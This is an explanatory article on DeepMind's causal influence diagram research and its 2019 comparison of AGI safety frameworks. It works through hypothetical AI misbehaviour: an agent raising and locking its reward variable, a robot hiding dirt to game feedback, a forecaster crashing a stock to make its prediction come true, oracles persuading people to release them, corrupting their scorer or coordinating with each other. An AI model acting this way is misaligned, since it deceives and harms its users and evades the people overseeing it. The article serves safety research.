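# The causal incentives research program and its comparison of AGI safety frameworks

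## Influence diagrams and how they reached AGI safety

The causal incentives research program, begun at the AI company DeepMind in 2019, uses diagrams of cause and effect to study the incentives of artificial agents. In this research, an agent has an incentive to learn or influence something if doing so would help it achieve its objective in its surroundings. The program's main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could exceed human performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks.

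The program's basic tool is the causal influence diagram (CID), a causal graph in which some nodes stand for an agent's decisions and others for the quantities the agent tries to maximize. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019), by four DeepMind researchers, used this notation to compare the leading proposals for safe AGI. The notation is much older than the paper. Its parts come from decision analysis, game theory and statistics, and most of them originally had nothing to do with AI safety.

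### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. X is then a parent of Y, and every variable reachable from X by following arrows is a descendant of X. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a burglar and a small earthquake can each set off an alarm, and the alarm affects whether the security company calls.

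The graph gives only the structure. A causal model adds numbers: a range of values for each variable, and a probability distribution for it given its parents. Multiplying these distributions gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. In the alarm case,

P(burglar, earthquake, alarm, call) = P(burglar) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) × P(call | alarm).

The arrows matter most when someone intervenes, which means setting a variable from outside and overriding its usual causes. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains this with a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler is on half the time. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and 0.1 when it is off. Anyone who sees healthy grass should conclude with probability 0.9 that the sprinkler is on, written P(on | healthy) = 0.9. But anyone who transplants healthy grass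 onto the lawn learns nothing about the sprinkler, so P(on | do(healthy)) = 0.5, where "do" marks an intervention. Turning the sprinkler on makes the grass healthy with probability 0.9, which is also the probability that the grass is healthy when someone observes that the sprinkler is on.

A table of how often the two variables occur together doesn't show which way the arrow should point. A graph with the arrow running from grass to sprinkler would fit the table equally well but give the wrong answer about transplanting. It would therefore be a valid Bayesian network, which only has to match the statistics, but not a valid causal one.

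Counterfactual questions require still more detail. To ask whether this healthy lawn would have been healthy with the sprinkler off, one must specify, for each variable, a function that determines its value from its parents and background noise. Carey gives two models of the lawn that make the same predictions for every possible intervention but differ on a counterfactual, so even a complete set of experiments would not distinguish them.

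### What one variable reveals about another

Many questions about incentives depend on whether one more fact would help an agent, given what it already knows. A test called d-separation checks this using only the diagram's arrows. It applies to two variables and a set Z of variables whose values are already known. A path between the two variables may run with or against the arrows, and it is active if information can pass through every intermediate node. There are three cases for each such node.

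- In a chain, X → M → Y, information passes unless M is in Z. A burglary makes a call from the security company more likely, but for someone who already knows that the alarm went off, the call adds nothing.
- In a fork, X ← M → Y, information also passes unless M is in Z. Physical activity raises both a person's step count and the person's fitness, so the step count is evidence about fitness until one knows the activity itself.
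- In a collider, X → M ← Y, information passes only if M or one of its descendants is in Z. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated in general. Once the alarm has gone off, however, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because it explains the alarm.

If no path between two variables is active, they are d-separated and therefore independent given Z, whatever the numbers in the model. If some path is active, they are dependent for at least some choice of numbers, but perhaps not for the numbers that hold in reality. The same asymmetry applies to every later result that infers an incentive from a graph, so the arrows can rule out an incentive but can only show that one is possible, not that it exists.

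### Decisions, utilities and information links

A CID has three kinds of node. Chance nodes are ordinary variables, such as the weather or the state of a machine. Decision nodes are the variables the agent sets. Utility nodes have real-number values, and the agent tries to maximize their sum. In the June 2019 comparison, decisions are squares and utilities are diamonds. The February paper uses rectangles and octagons instead.

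Arrows into chance and utility nodes represent causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which the authors draw as a dotted line. When the agent decides, it knows the values of the variables linked to the decision in this way, and no others.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible decision for each thing the agent might observe. A CID model specifies probabilities for every node except the decisions, so choosing a policy fills the only gap and makes it possible to calculate the agent's expected utility:

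V(π) = E[sum of the utility nodes | π].

An optimal policy maximizes this number. Because the model leaves the decision open, one can add or remove an information link, keep all the other numbers, and recalculate.

For example, suppose a state S is 0 or 1 with equal chance. An agent chooses an action A, also 0 or 1, and the utility U is 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. The causal arrows are S → U and A → U.

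Suppose first that there is an information link from S to A. The policy "copy the state" then matches every time, and expected utility is 1. Now remove the link. The agent can no longer make its action depend on the state, so its whole policy comes down to one number p, the probability of choosing 1. Half the time the state is 1 and the agent matches it with probability p. The other half of the time the state is 0 and the agent matches it with probability 1 − p. Expected utility is therefore

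½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. No amount of cleverness on the agent's part improves on a coin toss. The difference between the two cases, 0.5, is the value of information of S, a quantity that the decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced in 1966.

The example also shows what d-separation is for. Suppose the agent cannot see S but can read a sensor that reports S correctly 80 percent of the time. Copying the sensor earns 0.8 on average. Now suppose the agent also has a logbook containing an imperfect copy of the sensor's readings. The only path from the logbook to the state runs through the sensor, whose value the agent already knows, so the path is blocked and the logbook cannot help the agent, however accurate it is. Everitt and colleagues make this point with a system that recommends calorie intake based on a fitness tracker's step count. Seeing the user's actual physical activity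 could improve the recommendation, but an estimate of walking distance computed from the same step count could not.

Reasoning from the graph alone is limited because the same arrows can also fit a case where seeing the state is worth nothing to the agent. If the state is always 1, for example, the agent earns 1 by always choosing 1, whether or not it sees the state.

### Reinforcement learning and the idea of a framework

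Most of the proposals that the program has examined start from reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. A self-driving car might receive a positive reward for reaching its destination and negative ones for causing accidents or breaking traffic rules. The designer uses the reward to represent what the user wants, but an agent may find a way to collect reward without doing the task.

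The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent acts, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the action. The state determines the reward. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws a single step with four nodes. The first state and the action both have arrows to the second state, the second state has an arrow to the reward, and an information link runs from the first state to the action. Longer processes repeat the pattern, with one reward node for each step.

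The diagrams deliberately leave out the agent's learning algorithm. The June comparison, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, defines a framework as a way of building or training an AI system, or of situating it in an environment, so that it learns or achieves some goal. Reinforcement learning is one example, and reinforcement learning in which the agent learns the reward from human feedback is another. A safety framework is one designed to highlight or address a problem in AGI safety. Everitt and colleagues accepted that actual behavior depends on the algorithm and the task, but they thought such details could obscure patterns common to all capable agents within one framework. This approach assumes that capable agents come close to optimal behavior, and the diagrams are of little use without that assumption.

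### From decision trees to causal diagrams

Influence diagrams came out of decision analysis, which helps people and firms choose under uncertainty. Shachter, in *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (1985, online 2013), credits Miller, Merkhofer and Howard with developing them in 1976 as a computer-aided modeling tool, and Howard and Matheson with extending them in 1981. Until then, the standard tool was the decision tree, which grows very quickly because it has a separate branch for every sequence of choices and chance events. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), Howard and Matheson recall that a single diagram, showing both the order of decisions and who knows what, replaced awkward work with trees. Their *Influence Diagrams* (1984, reprinted 2005), the founding article, presented the diagrams as something a computer could process and people with no technical training could still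 read. In 2019, DeepMind's researchers likewise offered their diagrams as an accessible introduction to the main safety frameworks.

Two short assessments published in December 2005 in *Decision Analysis*, the journal that reprinted the founding article, differ on how much the early diagrams mattered to AI. *The influence of influence diagrams on artificial intelligence* describes a substantial impact on AI research. *Influence diagrams: historical and personal perspectives* describes only a mild one, which it attributes to the original version's lack of formal underpinning for several features that make graphical models useful, including the explicit encoding of independences. If the second account is right, the 1970s diagrams could not have supported the later safety work by themselves, because the central results of that work depend on d-separation.

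Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. They published *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* as a symposium paper in 2001 and as a journal article in 2003. In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to build a patio and whether to poison a tree in Bob's yard that would block its ocean view. Bob can see whether the tree is sick, but not why, and can call a tree doctor. Alice needs to know how Bob responds to a sick tree to decide whether to poison it. Bob does not need to know Alice's policy on poisoning, because seeing whether the tree is sick gives him all the information that matters for his choice. Koller and Milch therefore call Bob's decision strategically relevant to Alice's, but not the reverse, and they give a test for strategic relevance that uses only the graph.

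They also showed that an influence diagram can be much smaller than a game tree for the same problem. In their example, landowners along a new road each see only the nearest plots before building. The diagram grows in proportion to the number of owners, while the game tree grows exponentially. But when different choices lead to quite different situations, a naive diagram can be exponentially larger than the tree.

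Heckerman and Shachter pointed out in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) that an ordinary influence diagram represents conditional independence, and may have no arrow from one variable to another even though the first causes the second. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman, 1994, online 2013) had already used the term "causal influence diagram" for a special class of diagrams. Heckerman and Shachter required only that anything a decision affects be a descendant of that decision. For counterfactuals, they also required all such descendants to be deterministic functions of their parents.

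The statistician Philip Dawid objected to that last requirement in 2002, in "Influence Diagrams for Causal Modelling and Inference". The requirement forces the modeler to write down exact relationships that the modeler may know nothing about, and the choice of relationships can change the answer to a counterfactual question. Dawid also showed that influence diagrams could be used for causal inference in general. As *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) describes the result, a diagram may mix random variables with non-random ones, such as a treatment that somebody sets, and the graphical methods for random variables, including d-separation, still apply unchanged. Carey's thesis traces the causal reading of influence diagrams to this work.

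Unlike Heckerman and Shachter, who required causal arrows only downstream of decisions, the DeepMind papers required them across the whole environment. This lets researchers ask what an agent would gain from influencing any variable in the diagram without first adding a decision node to represent the influence.

### Safety research before the diagrams

By 2018 there were many proposals for AGI safety but no common way of stating them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gave a prose survey of the known problems and the work on solving them. The proposals were difficult to compare because they used different concepts and assumptions. For example, reward modeling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning are both ways of making an agent learn a person's preferences. The agent learns from human feedback in the first and by watching a human act in the second, but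 it was not easy to tell from the original papers what the important difference was. Research on particular dangers, such as an agent interfering with its reward or its off switch, was also hard to compare because it often relied on philosophical argument or on a mathematical model built for that one danger.

Tom Everitt's doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), was an early move toward treating several of these problems together. A companion report from June of that year, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), sets out a two-step procedure. The first step is to draw the agent and its environment as a causal graph, including any part of the agent that its own actions could change. The second is to examine each node. If the node is a function, such as the reward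 function, the questions are whether the designer may have specified it wrongly and whether the agent could modify it. If it is a signal, they are whether it could be misleading and whether the agent could tamper with it.

When the designer fixes the reward function in advance, for instance, the agent's action is supposed to affect only the state of the world. The graph has three other arrows from the action, each representing a way the design can fail. The first leads to the reward signal. In a hypothetical case, a program that administers a computer system finds the variable in memory that tracks its reward, raises it, and encrypts the machine so that nobody can lower it again. The second leads to the reward function, which an agent with access to software updates might replace. The third leads to the agent's observations, as when a surveillance system rewarded for low crime could short-circuit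 its own cameras.

This was more systematic than a survey, but the graphs were causal graphs without separate node types for decisions and utilities. They showed that an action could influence the reward signal. Whether the agent would benefit from influencing it depended on its objective, which was specified in a formula outside the graph, so each claim about such a benefit needed its own theorem.

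Everitt, Ortega, Barnes and Legg gave this as the reason for changing notation in February 2019. With decisions and utilities in the graph, they could prove two general rules that applied to any diagram with a single decision. One identified the variables an agent could benefit from observing, and the other identified those it could benefit from influencing. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon in 1998, and Lauritzen and Nilsson in 2001, had already shown how to recognize observations that are useless for a decision. This work was mostly used to speed up the search for a good policy by deleting information links that made no difference. The DeepMind researchers instead used it as evidence about the agent, so they also wanted to know which variables the agent cannot see but would like to.

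They use a well-known admissions case to show what the extra nodes add. The University of California, Berkeley, had admitted men at a higher rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Two hypothetical universities could both base their decisions on the applicant's choice of department, but for different reasons. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students. The other wants fewer women and uses department choice as a proxy for gender. In an ordinary causal graph, the path from gender through department to admission is identical for the two. Adding each university's objective as a node distinguishes them, because only the second might benefit from knowing an applicant's gender. The researchers concede that an outsider often cannot find out a university's objective, but they consider machine learning an easier case because whoever trains a system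 chooses its objective and knows what information it receives.

The rules published in February 2019 covered one agent making one decision. A reinforcement learning agent acts repeatedly, and several of the safety proposals involve a second agent or a human who also acts. The researchers promised a second part for those settings, but it had not yet appeared when they and their colleagues began to draw diagrams of the proposals.

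## The 2019 comparison of AGI safety frameworks

The June 2019 comparison, by Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg, is a short paper, mostly thirteen diagrams with a paragraph or two on each. Everitt and colleagues divided the frameworks into two families. Seven diagrams show systems that act in an environment step by step and collect reward, as in the Markov decision processes described above, and the other six show systems that answer questions.

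The February rules were limited to single decisions. They cover a system that gives one answer to one question, but not the acting systems, because all seven diagrams of those systems contain several decisions.

### Systems that act in an environment

The first diagram shows ordinary reinforcement learning over three time steps. It addresses no safety problem but is the base for the other six. The agent sees the current state and already knows how the environment works and how reward depends on the state. The second diagram removes that knowledge and adds two nodes, one for what the agent doesn't know about how states follow one another and one for what it doesn't know about rewards. Past states and rewards are now evidence about these unknowns, so the agent also needs information links from those past states and rewards. In the third diagram, the agent gets only partial observations of the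 state.

These three diagrams treat the rule that turns states into rewards as fixed. The fourth gives the rule a node at every time step, so it can represent an agent that alters the rule. The agent's actions can affect the rule and, through it, later rewards, which gives the agent a reason to change the rule instead of doing the task. Safety researchers often call this form of reward tampering wireheading. In the fifth diagram, which shows a remedy, the agent simulates the likely results of different policies and scores them all with its current reward rule, so it gains nothing by changing the rule later.

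The researchers point out that the fourth diagram describes the same process as the first, but with the state split into two nodes, one for the reward rule and one for everything else. When the state is a single node, tampering is just one more way to reach a state with a high reward. Whether the danger is visible therefore depends on how finely the diagram divides the state.

### Two ways of learning what a person wants

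The last two diagrams in this family show reward modeling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Both are for tasks where nobody can write down a good reward function in advance, and both diagrams contain a node H for the person's preferences, which the agent cannot see. The contrast between them is one of the paper's two main results.

In reward modeling, a person gives feedback on what the agent has done so far. The feedback can consist of preferences between outcomes, demonstrations, numerical scores or rough sketches of how reward should vary. A model trained on the feedback then computes the reward:

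feedback at step i = G(states and actions up to step i, H)

reward at step i = M(state at step i, given all earlier feedback).

G is the process that produces the feedback, and M is the reward model. The preferences affect the reward only through the feedback, along the path H → feedback → reward.

In CIRL, the human and the agent act in the same environment and try to maximize the same rewards, but only the human knows what the rewards are. The reward at each step is a function of the state and H, so an arrow goes directly from H to the reward. H also influences the human's actions, which affect the next state. The agent watches these actions and tries to work out H from them.

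A made-up example of a household robot shows why the extra node matters. The robot can scrub a dirty floor, which succeeds with probability 0.7, or push the dirt under a rug. Its owner values a clean floor at 1 and a dirty floor at 0, whether or not the dirt is visible. But the owner checks under the rug only one time in four, and otherwise approves of what looks like a clean floor. A reward model trained on this feedback gives an average reward of 0.75 for hiding the dirt and 0.7 for scrubbing, so the robot hides the dirt. Under CIRL, hiding the dirt earns 0 because the owner's approval doesn't determine the reward.

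This doesn't make CIRL the safer system to build. A CIRL robot could watch its owner tidy up before guests arrive, wrongly conclude that the owner only wants floors that look clean, and also sweep dirt under the rug. It would do so because of a false belief about its owner, which further observation may correct if its assumptions about how people act are sound. The other robot is correctly maximizing the wrong reward, so more ability would only make it better at hiding dirt.

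The diagrams also differ in what the agent learns about its own success. A CIRL agent never sees its rewards and may not know how well it did even at the end, because its reward is tied directly to preferences that only the human knows. This also leaves engineers with no reward signal to use in training. In discussion after publication, the researchers described CIRL as a high-level framework that includes little detail about how the agent infers preferences from actions. Reward modeling specifies a reward that a computer can calculate, but that reward depends on feedback that may be wrong.

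The reward model M appears in the formula, but the researchers left it out of the diagram to keep the picture simple. Anyone asking whether an agent would gain by altering the model has to add a node for it. The diagram does need H, because different pieces of feedback from one person tend to agree although none of them causes the others, and H is the common cause that explains the agreement.

### Predictions that make themselves true

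Systems that answer questions look safer than systems that act, because they don't intervene directly in the world or plan far ahead. In the simplest case, supervised learning, the system receives an input, such as an image, and gives an answer, such as a description of it. Training rewards the system for matching a label that its answer cannot affect. A theorem prover whose proofs a computer can check has the same structure, as do the proposals Tool AI and act-based agents. After training, the system still answers as if its answers had no effect on what it predicts, even if they do.

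The label may instead come from the world after people have read the answer. For example, a system that forecasts stock prices might receive its reward after traders have acted on the forecast. The diagram then contains the path answer → state of the world → reward. By the February rule, the system may gain from changing the world because there is an arrow from the world to the reward, and it is able to change the world because there is an arrow from the answer to the world.

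In an invented example, a stock will be worth either 100 or 0 in a week. If nobody reads a forecast, the stock ends at 100 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4. Investors trust the forecaster, so if it announces 0, they sell and the stock ends at 0 with probability 0.95. An announcement of 100 changes nothing. The forecaster earns a reward of 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one.

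| Forecaster | Expected reward for announcing 100 | Expected reward for announcing 0 | Its forecast | Chance that the stock ends at 100 after people read the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, trained on similar stocks whose forecasts nobody read | 0.60 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Rewarded after people read the forecast | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.60 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.60 |

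The forecaster in the middle row is by far the most accurate of the three, with 95 percent of its forecasts correct. It achieves this by cutting the stock's expected value from 60 to 5. A reward for being right is enough to produce this behavior, even if the forecaster has no wish to harm the company. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would choose it over the other two.

A better scoring method does not automatically help. Suppose the forecaster may announce any number and receives a penalty equal to the squared error. For a stock whose forecast nobody reads, the best announcement is the average, 60, with an expected penalty of 2,400. If people trust the forecast, announcing 0 lowers the expected penalty to 500. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome does best by reporting what it believes. In *Incentivizing honest performative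 predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed that this is generally no longer true when forecasts can influence outcomes. For questions with two possible answers, if the forecast's influence is bounded, they could design scoring rules under which the best report is arbitrarily close to what the forecaster believes after making it. They proved that no such rules exist for more than two outcomes.

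### The counterfactual oracle

The forecaster in the last row of the table comes from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017). In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst case, in which the oracle could be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an oracle of the usual kind would give such an answer.

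Their remedy is to make sure that people never read an answer that can earn a reward. Usually the oracle answers, receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. The oracle's expected reward for an answer is therefore

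probability of erasure × expected score of the answer, given erasure.

The answer cannot change the first factor. It cannot change the outcome in the second factor either, because nobody has read it. The best answer is therefore the best forecast of what would happen if no one saw it.

If erasures happen 1 percent of the time in the stock example, announcing 100 gives the oracle an average reward of 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, and announcing 0 gives it 0.004. In the other 99 percent of cases, announcing 0 would still ruin the company, but the oracle would get no reward for it. The best answer is the same for any erasure probability above zero.

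In their February 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues had already drawn this procedure as a pair of diagrams. No arrow leads to the reward when people read the answer, and no arrow leads from the answer to the world when nobody reads it, so the system never has both a reason and the means to influence the world. The June paper used a single diagram, a twin network, which the computer scientists Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl had introduced in 1994 for counterfactual questions. It contains two copies of the world. The answer affects the copy in which people read it, while the reward depends on the copy in which they don't.

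The oracle has no incentive to influence the world, but its answers still do. Suppose the stock would have a 0.6 chance of ending at 0 if the oracle made no announcement. The oracle would announce 0 because that is its best forecast, investors would sell, and that chance would rise to 0.95.

A counterfactual oracle's forecasts can also be wrong when people use them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as such an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after people read a prediction of 6. The network's error went to zero only for predictions that nobody read.

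Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the counterfactual approach because people who consult an oracle know they will read its answer, so an answer that assumes they won't "describes the wrong world". For the company above, a prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Economists showed in 1954 that such self-consistent public predictions can exist, in reply to earlier claims that publicity makes social prediction impossible.

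Often, more than one forecast is self-consistent. In Heitzig's example, investors will read a forecast of a startup's chance of success, and announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 would make that forecast correct. An oracle that picks one is therefore choosing the founder's chance of success. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of values calculated by a fixed rule, which leaves it no choice. Under a mild assumption, this set is the range from the forecast that assumes nobody reads the answer to the self-consistent value that repeated questioning would reach. For the fictional company, the same reasoning gives a range from 6 to 10.5. Reporting a range avoids both the oracle's error and the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts, but it gives the user a less definite answer.

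Other researchers kept the aim of the counterfactual oracle but changed its design. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, moved the erasures from the real world into the oracle's model, where people always see a blank screen. No real answer has to be erased, but the oracle must predict how people behave in front of a blank screen without ever having observed it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset and never rewarding or selecting it for the effects of its answers. In terms of the 2019 diagrams, this is closer to supervised learning than to the oracle. When several self-consistent answers exist, separate code that people can inspect chooses among them.

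### What the oracle takes for granted

The June paper presented the counterfactual oracle as a fix for the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. When the researchers posted the paper on a forum for AI safety research, one reader objected that the design relies on two unproved assumptions. It assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automated system that scores it, and that this system correctly measures the quantity people asked about. The reader thought it dangerous to rely on this sort of clever engineering, which tends to produce safeguards that nobody knows how to break but that may still fail. The researchers agreed that their argument was valid only under those assumptions.

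Armstrong and O'Rourke stated the first assumption when they proposed the design. The diagram represents it as a missing arrow from the answer to the scoring system. If the arrow belongs there, the conclusion can change. For example, if some string of characters has a 0.7 chance of corrupting the scoring program so that it records a correct forecast, an oracle that knows about the string expects a higher score from giving it than from giving the honest answer, which has a 0.6 chance of being right. The diagram shows that the incentive disappears if the arrow is absent, but it is not evidence that the arrow is absent.

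In a September 2019 forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) explained what the oracle adds to ordinary supervised learning. A system trained once on old data may do badly when circumstances change. The oracle keeps learning, and a random draw after each answer determines whether that question is used for training. If the oracle cannot predict the draw, it has to behave the same way in training and in use.

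Dai at first held that self-fulfilling predictions were impossible if the scoring program only measured the distance between the answer and an independently produced label. After discussion with other forum members, Dai came to think that training might produce a system that actually tries to minimize that distance, and that such a system could look for a way to change the label. Dai also listed dangers that remain even if the scoring is secure. For example, an oracle that expects a hostile party to take over its reward signal might give answers that favor that party.

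A participant in the same discussion raised a further problem with using several oracles. Suppose two firms forecast the same stock with separate oracles and separate random erasures. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, people can usually still read the second's. If the second predicts 0, the stock will probably collapse, so the first does best by predicting 0 too. The same is true with the roles reversed. Each oracle can therefore keep predicting 0 because the other does, and the company fails, even though neither oracle's answer ever affects its own reward. The twin network in the June paper cannot represent this problem because it contains only one oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke had warned against the related mistake of asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

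### Questions whose answers nobody can check

A counterfactual oracle also needs someone to find out the correct answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking it whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. Everitt and colleagues give the harder example of asking how to secure a healthy climate a hundred years from now. Waiting a century for each reward is too slow for training, and following bad advice in the meantime could be very harmful.

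Debate, a proposal from 2018, deals with this by having two systems argue before a human judge. Each proposes an answer and criticizes the other's, and the one that convinces the judge receives the reward. In the diagram, the rewards depend on the judge's decision, and no separate node represents whether the winning answer is true. The researchers acknowledge that the answer isn't guaranteed to be true, but they think the exchange gives the judge a powerful way to find flaws. The diagram doesn't specify how the judge decides, which determines whether a debater does better by being right or by being persuasive.

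Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) breaks a hard question into easier ones. Weaker systems answer the easier questions, a person combines their answers into a guess at the answer to the hard one, and a stronger system learns to give that guess directly. That system can then help train a still stronger one. The diagram shows that this is supervised learning with an approximation in place of the correct label, so the next system also learns any error in the person's guess. The researchers tried drawing the earlier systems as agents too, but found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight. They also chose not to draw the helpers as agents in the version of reward modeling in which trained agents help people give feedback.

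The last diagram shows comprehensive AI services, the engineer Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a large collection of specialized systems. One service might model the world while another makes plans, and each has limited resources and a short-term goal. Every service has its own decision and utility, and one service's output can be another's input. The collection as a whole has no utility node. Drexler's main concern is what such collections could do together, and the researchers concede that a notation built around agents doesn't capture this naturally.

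### Which results were new

The June paper did not rank the frameworks or recommend one. It proved no theorem and reported no experiment. Its diagrams do not include probabilities, so they do not show how strong an incentive is. A reader could not learn from the paper alone whether reward modeling or debate was better for a given task.

Most of the dangers the paper described were already familiar to safety researchers. It calls self-fulfilling prophecies a well-known problem and cites earlier work, some of it more than a decade old, for the idea of scoring future states with the current reward function. The oracle dates from 2017, and the causal analysis of its incentives had already appeared in the February paper.

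The paper's new contribution was its comparisons between frameworks. The clearest one contrasts a framework in which human feedback sits between preferences and reward with one in which an arrow runs directly from preferences to reward. The paper also showed that Tool AI and the counterfactual oracle, which look like different proposals, both work by breaking the path from the answer through the world to the reward. The twin network was a new way to draw the oracle, and the researchers expected the same device to solve incentive problems in many other settings, though they did not work out another case.

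Holtman credits the paper with starting the project of modeling and comparing safety frameworks in this notation. Holtman took up the project in the second half of 2019, trying to diagram methods that make an agent indifferent to certain events, such as someone pressing its off switch. This was much harder than expected, because ordinary causal influence diagrams could show such an agent at work, but their arrows did not show its indifference. Holtman eventually used two diagrams for each agent, one for the world it learns from and one for the world it plans in.

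## Incentive concepts and the founding of the working group

In the June 2019 comparison, the DeepMind researchers mostly judged incentives by eye, following the arrows in a diagram from an agent's action to its reward and looking for variables along the way that the agent would benefit from changing. By early 2021, they and several new collaborators had precisely defined four incentive concepts and found a test for each that anyone can apply to a diagram.

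One of the new collaborators was Ryan Carey of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. Carey recalls talking with Everitt in 2019 about how Pearl's causal models might apply to problems in AI safety. In 2020, Carey, Eric Langlois, Everitt and Legg wrote a workshop paper, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, which added two concepts to the two in the February 2019 paper. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) then combined the two papers for AAAI, a leading AI conference, and settled the names of the concepts.

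| Concept | Question | Earlier name |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | What would the agent gain from knowing before it decides? | Observation incentive |
| Response incentive | Which changes in the environment affect the decision under every optimal policy? | None |
| Value of control | What would the agent gain from setting, if it could? | Intervention incentive |
| Instrumental control incentive | What can the agent influence in order to gain utility? | Control incentive |

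Like the February rules, all four tests apply only to diagrams with a single decision. They can still cover an agent that acts repeatedly if one treats the choice of its whole policy as the decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that the drawback is no longer being able to say which of the agent's actions an incentive belongs to.

### Value of information and useless links

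The value of information of a variable X compares the agent's best results with and without an information link from X to the decision D:

value of information of X = V*(with X → D) − V*(without X → D),

where V* is the highest expected utility that any policy achieves. In the earlier example of an agent that tries to match a random state, this was 1 − ½ = ½. The definition doesn't apply to variables that the decision affects, because a link from one of them back to the decision would create a loop.

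To test whether a variable X can have value of information for a decision D, one first adds a link from X to D if the diagram lacks one. If X is then d-separated from the utility nodes that D can affect, given D and everything else the agent observes, X has no value of information, whatever numbers the model uses. Otherwise, some choice of numbers gives X a positive value.

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its reward depends on accuracy. Race influences which school an applicant attends, the school influences the quality of their education, and education influences their grade. Gender is assumed to influence none of these. The school can have value of information because an open path runs from it through education and grade to accuracy. Gender's only path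 to accuracy runs through the prediction, which is one of the given variables, so gender cannot have value of information.

The link from gender to the prediction is therefore useless, or "nonrequisite". Deleting every useless information link produces a smaller diagram, which the researchers call the minimal reduction. The agent can perform just as well without those links, because at least one optimal policy ignores them. The criteria for response incentives and value of control both use this smaller diagram.

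### Response incentives

A change in the environment can affect a decision even if the agent never observes the changed variable directly. To define this, let ε stand for all the background noise in one particular situation. D(ε) is the agent's decision in that situation, and Dₓ(ε) is the decision the same policy would produce if someone had set X to the value x. The policy responds to X if

Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε)

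for at least one x and one ε. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A diagram allows a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D.

In the grade example, race has no value of information, because the model already has the school as an input. But a path runs from race through school to the prediction, so a response incentive on race is possible. If the same applicant had been of another race, they might have gone to a different school and received a different prediction. Fairness researchers call a decision counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, would have changed the decision. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair exactly when the attribute has a response incentive.

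The university can remove this incentive by leaving the school out of the model's inputs. But race may then have value of information, because no remaining input makes it redundant. If someone later added an input that happened to correlate with race, the model could become more accurate by using it.

### Value of control and instrumental control

The value of control of X is the gain from letting the agent decide how X behaves:

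value of control of X = max over π and g of E[U | π, g] − max over π of E[U | π].

Here U is the agent's total utility, π is its policy, and g is a new rule for X that may use only the variables that already have arrows into X. In the matching example, an agent that couldn't see the state but could fix it at 1 would match it every time, so control of the state is also worth ½.

Value of control is possible if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. The full diagram of the grade predictor contains the path gender → prediction → accuracy, so if the useless links were not deleted, the model would seem able to gain from controlling applicants' gender.

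An agent may be unable to control something it would gain from controlling. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of a man deciding whether to water his lawn. He would benefit from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler has no effect on it.

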